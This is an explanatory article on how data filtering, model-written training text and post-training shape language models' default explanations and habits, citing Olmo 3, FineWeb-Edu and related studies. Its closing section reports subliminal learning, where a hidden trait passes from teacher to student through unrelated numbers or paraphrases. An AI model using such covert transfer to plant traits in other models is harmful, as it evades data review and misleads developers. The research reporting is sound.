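# How training data and safety tuning shape the concepts and reasoning habits of language models

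## What are a model's concepts and habits of reasoning, and where in training can they change?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, samples one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on billions of numbers in the model called parameters, which are set during training. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

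Language model developers choose the training text and which answers to reward. Those choices affect what a model knows and what it refuses to do. They can also affect which metaphor it uses for the immune system, which cause it names first when asked why a shop closed, and whether it checks its arithmetic.

A model's *conceptual vocabulary* is the words, categories, examples and metaphors it tends to use when the prompt doesn't specify them. Asked how the immune system works, a model may describe an army repelling invaders, when a gardener pulling weeds would work as well. The creature metaphors in OpenAI's models are a real example. A *default explanation* is the cause or motive a model gives most often when several are defensible. For example, a shop may have closed because of high rent, online competition or bad management. If a model names online competition first in eight answers out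 of ten, that is its default explanation. A *reasoning habit* is a recurring pattern in how a model works through problems, such as checking that everyone's share of a restaurant bill adds up to the total. These habits appear in the reasoning trace, the text that many models write before the final answer.

All of these are rates, so one answer that mentions an army establishes nothing about a model's vocabulary, though a hundred answers to the same question might. The terms describe what a model writes and leave open whether it has anything resembling a belief.

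### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data, the code and saved copies of the models (checkpoints) from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models.

Developers make the first decisions before training, when they filter the corpus. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules about web addresses, length, repetition and language (English only) removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then used one small program to sort the pages by topic, into 24 groups, and another to score their quality. They trained the quality classifier to tell instruction data, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations apart from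 ordinary web text, so a page scores well if it resembles those. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, name the definition of such filters as one place where developers' values can enter a model implicitly. The developer also decides how often each kind of page appears. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted benchmark results, which gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does. The highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times.

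In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of this mixture, which has about 5.9 trillion tokens. The developer has already made most decisions about content, but still sets the model's size and the length and speed of training. Ettinger and colleagues report that this stage used over 90% of their computing, so researchers rarely repeat it just to find out where a metaphor came from. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

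Midtraining continues with a much smaller and more carefully selected set of text, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. At this size, developers can include text that other models write for specific purposes. About 8% of the Olmo mix consists of reasoning traces, some of which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote for tasks that call for backtracking, evaluating one's own work and five other skills. In a small trial, the Olmo team compared a run that included new reasoning data with a run on web text alone. The run with reasoning data scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (26.8 versus 18.4), but slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.7 versus 55.2). The team measured correct answers but not how often the model checked its work or backtracked, so it is unclear whether the data changed the model's reasoning habits or only its scores. A short further run on long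 documents completes the base model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer chooses the questions and, most importantly, the source of the answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes reasoning traces, the team used about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Where a program could check an answer, the team dropped the wrong ones. It also made a decision about the model's concepts by dropping traces with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values".

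Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, no human judged the answers at this stage. The chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. The developers therefore decided only how the two answers would contrast. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers raised the score to 72.9. Larger models write longer answers, so preference tuning on such pairs teaches a model to write longer answers as well as better ones. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the developers therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

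In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer chooses the prompts and how answers are scored, which is called the reward signal. Olmo 3 Think's RL training used roughly 105,000 prompts. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, code had to pass tests, and a judge model scored open-ended chat between 0 and 1. Because the mathematics reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces any way of working that reaches the correct answer more often, even if nobody intended it. When a judge model does the scoring, training also reinforces any phrasing that happens to raise the score.

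Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act on stated values. It has no stage of its own in this sequence. In Olmo 3 Think, safety data makes up about 4% of the fine-tuning examples and 6% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning prompts are grouped into mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 83.6 after the extended reinforcement learning run. Some of the chat prompts may bear on safety, but a stage can clearly change more than its listed targets.

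### Two mechanisms

Pretraining makes a model reproduce the frequencies of its corpus because of how the training penalty is calculated. At each token, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the corpus continues with "army" nine times in ten and with "gardener" once. A model that gives "army" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. If it gives "army" 99% instead, the penalty falls slightly when the next word is "army" but rises sharply when it is "gardener", and the average rises to 0.47. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. If a filter removed half of the "gardener" pages, the probability of "gardener" that minimizes the penalty would drop from 10% to about 5%.

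Real models depart from that ideal case. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text in which each set of worked problems had a recognisable format. One mixture contained TinyGSM, which has 12.3 million problems, and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, which has 1.8 million. After pretraining, the model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, although TinyGSM was the larger set even after the copying. Doubling the copies from four to eight left these shares about the same. A new question resembles several parts of the corpus at once, and counting documents does not predict how the model will generalise from them.

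Reinforcement learning starts from these probabilities and multiplies them. In a common form of it, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(p_new/p_old). Here p_old(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, p_new(y|x) is the probability after training, r(x,y) is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, no shift of a little probability from one answer to another can bring a gain. So r(x,y) − b·log(p_new/p_old) must have the same value for every answer to a given prompt, and therefore

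p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/b).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the probabilities must still add up to 1.

In an invented example, a metaphor appears in 1% of a model's answers, the answers containing it score 0.2 higher than the rest, and the penalty b is 0.1. The odds of the metaphor start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies them by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises them to 7.4 to 99, a share of about 6.9%. With half the penalty, b = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the share about 36%. A small but consistent score advantage can therefore turn an occasional metaphor into a habit. The result also depends on the starting share. At b = 0.1, a metaphor that starts in one answer out of 10,000 would still appear in fewer than one out of 1,000, and one that starts with zero probability would stay at zero.

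Training partly matches the formula, which gives the best possible end point, but a training run can miss that point. When Zhao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with b = 0.001 to a model with three formats in its pretraining data, almost all answers moved to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the questions. This fits the formula, since at that strength an accuracy lead of one percentage point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With b = 0.01, some answers in ordinary prose remained. But the model with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 switched to that format even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy dropped.

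Not every developer uses the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so the formula does not describe that stage. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring answers. The starting model still matters because an answer it never produces cannot earn a reward.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose someone reports that one company's assistant attributes poverty to personal choices and another's attributes it to economic structure, and says the training data caused the difference. That person is making three claims, which people often treat as one.

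It is easiest to show that the two models differ. This requires giving both models the same prompts, collecting enough answers from each and having a sound way to classify the answers.

Showing that training caused a difference in answers takes further evidence, because other things can also shape an answer, such as the hidden instructions a company places before the user's prompt, the randomness setting used when the model draws tokens, or the format in which it writes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show how to rule these out. They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 under identical settings and found that post-training reduced the variety of answers. To test whether writing a reasoning trace was responsible, they suppressed the trace. The variety did not return, so the cause lies in the trained parameters.

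The hardest claim to establish is that a particular training choice caused a difference, and even open checkpoints may not settle it. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct go through the same sequence of methods on different data, and they lose variety at different stages. The difference in data may not explain this, because Instruct starts from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, so the two also differ in starting point. Karouzos and colleagues write only that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data. To show causation, researchers have to change one choice, hold the rest fixed and train again, as Zhao and colleagues did with the copies of OpenMathInstruct1.

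Outsiders can seldom establish that a particular training choice caused a particular trait in the models people actually use, because most frontier developers do not disclose enough of their data. The problem extends to models whose parameters anyone can download. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models with undisclosed pretraining or midtraining data. They add that if the hidden data contain the test questions, training with a meaningless reward can raise scores as much as training with the correct one, and a researcher who cannot see the data may wrongly attribute the gain to the reward.

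Researchers usually get around this by training small models from scratch, but the results may not hold for larger models. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a model with 150 million parameters settled on TinyGSM's code after reinforcement learning, while a model with a billion parameters and the same pretraining mixture settled on ordinary prose, the format it had used least at the start.

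## What do the filters on pretraining data keep and remove?

Developers filter out most of the public web before training a language model. DCLM-Baseline, one of the best-known open training sets, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, as Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Rules about length, repetition and language can't measure how well a page explains something, so developers use quality classifiers, whose builders have to decide what counts as a good page.

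### How developers build a quality classifier

FineWeb-Edu, a public training set from the company Hugging Face, illustrates the usual method. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text that had already passed rule-based filters. They had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. Grading all of FineWeb this way would have taken too much computing, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page, they used 450,000 of the grades for this training. Even the small model took 6,000 hours on high-end chips to score all of FineWeb.

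The last step removes pages that score below a threshold. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb, reports that a threshold of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, or 36%.

Developers discard so much text because the filter raises test scores. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on a rival corpus with about a tenth as many tokens. MMLU consists largely of academic exam questions, so filtering for textbook-like pages gives a model an obvious advantage on it.

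Other classifiers, including Olmo 3's, learn without grades to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data this way. The choice of reference set, rather than a set of grading instructions, determines which text these classifiers rate highly.

### How a filter changes a default explanation

A filter can change which explanation is most common even if nobody compares the explanations. To return to the closed shop with invented numbers, suppose that of 1,000 web pages about closed shops, 600 blame the rent and 400 blame online competition. The rent pages are mostly forum posts and shopkeepers' blogs, and the competition pages are mostly business articles. The classifier gives chatty pages low scores, so the filter keeps 10% of the rent pages and 40% of the competition pages, which leaves 60 and 160. The share of pages that blame the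 rent has fallen from 60% to about 27%, and a model that reproduces the frequencies of its corpus would now blame online competition more often than rent.

The general rule is

odds of A after filtering = odds of A before × (share of A pages kept / share of B pages kept).

In the example, the ratio of A pages to B pages after filtering is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which gives A a share of 27%. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the shares, so a filter that keeps 1% of A and 4% of B has the same effect as one that keeps 10% and 40%. A looser filter usually brings the rates closer together. If it kept 50% of the A pages and 70% of the B pages, A would still have a share of 52%. When filters are applied in sequence, their ratios multiply, so a second filter with the same one-to-four ratio would cut A's share to about 9%. The same arithmetic applies to competing political accounts of poverty or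 crime.

This is a prediction about the corpus. A trained model may not follow it, as the TinyGSM experiments showed.

### What the scores respond to

In the invented example, the explanation changed because the classifier scored style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether real classifiers also score style. They had a large model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4 points. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. At the usual threshold of 3, about 6% of the pages (7% in the paper's abstract) would enter FineWeb-Edu only after rewriting.

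Some of that rise may be deserved, because a rewrite that drops menus and broken sentences is easier to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also accept that the automatic rewrites contain errors. But they found a second problem in the large model's grades, which the classifier learns from. Master's students graded 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The pages were drawn from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical disagreement is probably smaller. Developers who rewrite weak pages instead of dropping them also can't assume that a higher score means better content.

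Classifiers that learn from a reference set go wrong in another way, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain with a formula. A perfectly trained classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how common such pages are in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. A page therefore scores well if it is typical of the reference set and also rare elsewhere. Suppose that question-and-answer pages make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web. Their score is 0.5. Worked physics problems make up only 2% of the reference set but 0.1% of the web, so their score is about 0.95. A strict filter would keep the physics problems and might drop every question-and-answer page, even though the reference set has five times as many of those.

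Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by training models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring parts of a large web corpus. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with two of the reference sets, the models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The filter had raised test scores without making the corpus more like the reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad text.

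They also found that some of the scores depended on an irrelevant trait, the length of the text. OpenOrca, a popular reference set of instructions and answers, has shorter texts than the web does, and the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. The bias remained when the researchers changed the lengths of the OpenOrca examples, and disappeared only when they compared the examples with shorter web pages. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile, another reference set, had no such bias. A corpus filtered with OpenOrca would lose many of its long explanations, even though nobody chose shortness as a mark of quality.

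Even two classifiers built to the same scale can score a subject differently. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied the FineWeb-Edu recipe to Romanian, with a different large model as the grader. Pages about food made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in Romanian and English, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The researchers sorted pages by topic with different tools in each language, which may explain part of the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained further on the filtered Romanian text did better on translated benchmarks, but those benchmarks would not show whether it now draws more of its examples from cooking.

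### Whose writing disappears

Before FineWeb-Edu existed, researchers were already studying whose writing these filters keep. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of filter used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Lucy and colleagues (2024) studied web pages on which site owners describe themselves, and found that some quality filters select by topic in practice and that filters for English can remove English pages from some parts of the world.

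Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic detector to search 12 open training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" describes a habit. It made up about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter cut its share roughly thirtyfold. The exact numbers are uncertain, because three native speakers who checked a sample from another corpus found no features of the variety in more than half of the detected texts.

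Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Those texts were also about a third shorter on average, and length alone can affect a classifier's score, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia in their reference set, which is surprising because Wikipedia is so unlike everyday speech.

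Filtering also changes what remains of the dialect. The developers of C4, an older web corpus, removed every page that contained a word from a block list. Before this step, the most common feature of African American Language in the corpus was leaving out "is", as in "he running". Afterwards it was much rarer. About 12% of the texts left in C4 that were detected as African American Language share a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Among the detected texts in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, 51% seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of these didn't seem to come from a human. C4 therefore gives a model little African American Language to learn from, and much of it is imitation.

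Toxicity classifiers and block lists like C4's are meant to remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested five of these harm filters and two quality filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a named person. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at the highest rate. One list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A pornography filter should produce part of this difference, since the removed mentions of Western women were most often of pornographic actors. But a word list can't separate a pornographic page from a news report about someone who works in the industry.

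The two quality filters were poor substitutes for harm filters. The filter that used Wikipedia as its reference set kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged (93.5% elsewhere in the paper). The other, which used pages recommended by Reddit users, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the corpus by about 6% and 26% in relative terms. However, flagged sentences are not always harmful, and the harm filters often disagreed. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%.

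It is hard to tell how far any of this applies to commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe harm filters vaguely or, as in the reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, not at all.

### Removing a subject on purpose

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, Deas and colleagues, and Stranisci and Hardmeier measured text or filter scores without training a language model. Penedo, Nait Saada and Negoiță, with their colleagues, trained models but measured only how well they predicted text or answered benchmark questions. Rathi and Radford (2026) came closest to testing concepts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed one subject from the pretraining data and examined what the models then wrote about it.

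Such removal is meant to make models safer. Users can often get around a model's refusal to discuss subjects such as biological weapons, because the knowledge is still in the model. A model that never acquired the knowledge has much less to reveal. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subjects because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable ability in those subjects.

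In one study, researchers filtered single tokens instead of whole pages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, to find 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label FineWeb-Edu. During training, they either kept the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. This method can filter out a mention of salmonella in a page about growing vegetables and keep the rest, whereas a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page.

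The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. When placeholders replaced the medical tokens in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

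When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave fluent answers, but a judge model rated them far less correct than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both ten and twenty times less). One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another attributed dry lips to "cancer, heart disease, or other medical conditions". This second answer still named diseases and had the form of a medical answer, but it gave the wrong causes. Filtering seems to have changed which causes the model gives by default, though Rathi and Radford only give examples and did not count which causes the models named.

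The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a topic. A simple classifier could separate medical tokens from others using their internal activations almost as well as it could using the unfiltered model's. After some training on refusals, the model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and answered other questions normally. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model learns to tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This would explain why its activations poorly distinguished texts about neurology from texts about infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar.

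Filtering out toxic language seems to have a different effect. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it. Toxicity depends on how ordinary words are combined, so a model trained on all the words in an insult can still fail to recognise it.

Removal isn't permanent either, because anyone who has the model's parameters can train it on medical text until it learns what was filtered out. For the largest model, this took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase a subject from a model that has already been trained.

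### Do very large models still need filters?

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models of different sizes on a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, often repeating the text many times. The smallest models did worst on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. Even web pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

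Developers will need filters for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. They extrapolated a long way to reach this figure, from samples of up to 10 billion tokens.

They judged success mainly by how well a model predicts text, but models that do this equally well can still give very different explanations. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough, but they think such errors are too rare on the web to matter much. For each astronomy question from MMLU, they found on average about two documents that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. In the case of the closed shop, however,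 neither account is an error, and checking facts can't settle how often a model should give each.

Filtering could still have less effect on the explanations a large model gives. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process good and bad text separately, so that one doesn't interfere with the other. Such a model might also learn that rent is the usual explanation in forum posts and online competition is the usual one in business articles. Its default explanation would then depend less on how many forum posts the filter removed and more on which kind of page its answers resemble, which post-training largely determines. Mohri and colleagues didn't post-train their models, and testing this idea would mean training two large models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, giving both the same post-training and comparing how often they give each explanation.

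## What happens when models write the training data?

Besides filtering existing pages, developers add pages written by language models to the training data, partly because good web text is running short. A model trained on these pages can pick up the wording and explanations of the model that wrote them. In some experiments, models also picked up preferences that no reader could find in the text.

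### Rewriting, generating and imitating

In rewriting, a developer prompts a model to reword a web page, for example as a tutorial, so the content still comes from the page. A model can also write a textbook chapter from a few keywords, providing both the content and the wording. In distillation, the developer collects a teacher model's answers to a set of questions and trains a student model to imitate them.

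Rewriting is common among large developers. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using it heavily or benefiting from it. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the practice, and its list doesn't include how much rewritten text each model was trained on. Microsoft's early Phi models and Hugging Face's Cosmopedia corpus are the best-known examples of generating training text from scratch. Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned on other models' answers, which is a documented case of distillation.

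These practices should affect default explanations differently. Suppose that 60% of human-written pages about closed shops attribute the closure to rent, but only 20% of the pages a model writes from scratch do. If generated pages make up 30% of the corpus, the share that attributes the closure to rent falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If they make up 70%, it falls to 32%. Faithful rewriting would leave the share at 60%, but a prompt that turns each page into a mathematics problem might keep the old and new rent and drop the reason the shop closed.

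### How much rewritten text helps

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the main choices in rewriting. In a typical experiment, they had a model rewrite about 10.5 billion tokens of web text, mixed the result with an equal amount of original text, and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the mixture. They averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

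The rewriting prompt mattered most. With the same 1-billion-parameter generator, the average score ranged from 11.81 for a prompt that extracts knowledge into textbook-like passages to 15.31 for one that turns each page into a worked mathematics problem. Prompts for tables, question lists and tutorials also beat DCLM, the best unrewritten corpus, which scored 13.77. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.14, although quality classifiers rate pages higher when they are written in that style.

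Larger generators added little. With the mathematics prompt, a generator with 270 million parameters scored 13.80, one with 1 billion scored 15.31 and one with 27 billion scored 14.76. The main exception was a complicated prompt with instructions to plan before writing, which worked better with a generator of 4 billion parameters. DatologyAI found little gain above 3 billion.

The generator's model family mattered more than its size. Among six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 over four prompts, while the others averaged between 14.49 and 15.54. Niklaus and colleagues attribute part of this lead to SmolLM2's more varied outputs. Qwen 3 followed the mathematics prompt perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same introductory text, which the researchers call "template collapse". SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times, though just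 68% of its outputs had complete solutions. The researchers didn't test the effect of repetition separately, and SmolLM2 had already been fine-tuned on rewriting tasks, which could also explain its lead.

When one model writes a large amount of training data, its habits can appear throughout that data. For example, SmolLM2 wrote all 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released.

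Training on rewritten text alone, without original web text, lowered the score for all four new prompts, by 0.11 points for mathematics problems and 1.98 for tutorials. Most of the loss came on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a plausible way for a scene to continue. Niklaus and colleagues think this happens because the generators don't reproduce the linguistic variety of the web, though they didn't measure variety in what the trained models wrote. When they varied the rewritten share from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%.

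Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found a much lower share, about 30%. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted held-out text, such as Wikipedia articles. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on generated textbooks alone gave notably worse results.

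The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and so do many rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues warn that a format's resembling the tests is different from its being good in general. Predicting held-out text depends more on knowing how people write. The two groups also used different prompts and web text, so the measure is unlikely to be the only reason. But a developer who sets the share of model-written text by benchmark scores could end up with far more of it than one who sets it by prediction of held-out text.

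DatologyAI reports the largest benefits, using its own method, BeyondWeb, which combines several kinds of rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model with BeyondWeb text as 40% of its training data averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on ordinary web text. Some of that gain may come from filtering, because the pages rewritten for BeyondWeb were selected for high quality, while the comparison corpus had little filtering.

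In another DatologyAI experiment, simple summaries of web pages helped as much as Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a much larger model. Model-written text may therefore help mostly because it is denser, and less because it contains the larger model's knowledge. If so, developers can get much of the benefit while keeping the explanations on human-written pages.

### Vocabulary in human and model-written text

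Common-sense scores are an indirect measure of linguistic variety. A more direct one is how quickly new words appear as a text gets longer. Heaps' law describes this as

V(n) = K · n^β,

where V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens. K sets the starting level, and β sets how quickly the vocabulary keeps growing. Because β is below 1, new words become rarer as the text goes on.

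In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fitted this curve to answers that people had written to about 15,000 questions and instructions, and to answers from 12 language models. The human answers gave K = 12.51 and β = 0.6178, while GPT-4o's gave K = 21.00 and β = 0.5565. After 1,000 tokens, the formula predicts about 890 different words for people and 980 for GPT-4o. The curves cross at about 4,700 tokens, and after a million tokens the formula predicts about 63,700 different words for people and 45,800 for GPT-4o. A reader would not notice the difference in one answer, but a model trained on millions of GPT-4o's answers would be exposed to far fewer rare words than one trained on human answers.

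Vocabulary grew more slowly for all 12 models than for people. Schaffelder and Gatt also scored lexical diversity, which is higher when texts share fewer runs of words. People scored 89.15 and the models averaged 79.60, although the individual model scores in the paper's appendix average about 81.5. Diversity of meaning differed much less, at 0.971 for people and 0.951 for the models on a scale from 0 to 1.

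Some of the vocabulary gap probably comes from how the study was set up. GPT-4o's answers were almost three times as long as the human ones, so a million tokens cover about 4,600 questions for GPT-4o and 12,700 for people, and more questions bring in more subjects and names. The researchers also used sampling settings that favour likely words and exclude the least likely ones, which would shrink any model's vocabulary.

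Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama models on the different answers. The lexical diversity of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 75.1 before this training. It fell to 73.1 after training on the model's own answers, stayed at about 75.5 after training on answers from four models, and rose to 76.6 after training on human answers. The source of the answers thus slightly changed how varied the model's writing was. The single teacher was always a Llama model, and Llama had the least varied answers in its size group, so the higher score with four teachers may have come from using fewer Llama answers rather than from mixing several teachers.

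### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can look for repeated openings or missing words. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an influence that is harder to find, called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait.

In the basic experiment, the researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. They then train the student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, to imitate about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before training.

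The comparison also needs a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that was given no such instruction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data from a teacher without a preference can change how often a student expresses a preference.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with such controls and extended it to politicians. Their control version of Qwen2.5 named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The effect was uneven. Qwen students trained on the numbers of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral, a model from the French company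 Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

The trait can also pass through ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. Checking that a rewrite keeps the original page's meaning would not catch this transfer.

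### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of their argument, both start from parameters θ, and training has moved the teacher to θ + δ, where δ is small. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its product with δ:

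δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The product can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student that starts from other parameters has a different J and a different gap from the teacher, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the student will start to name owls, because the student could become more like the teacher in other ways. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas many experiments only give the teacher an instruction. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a certain direction and that the student learns to reproduce the shift.

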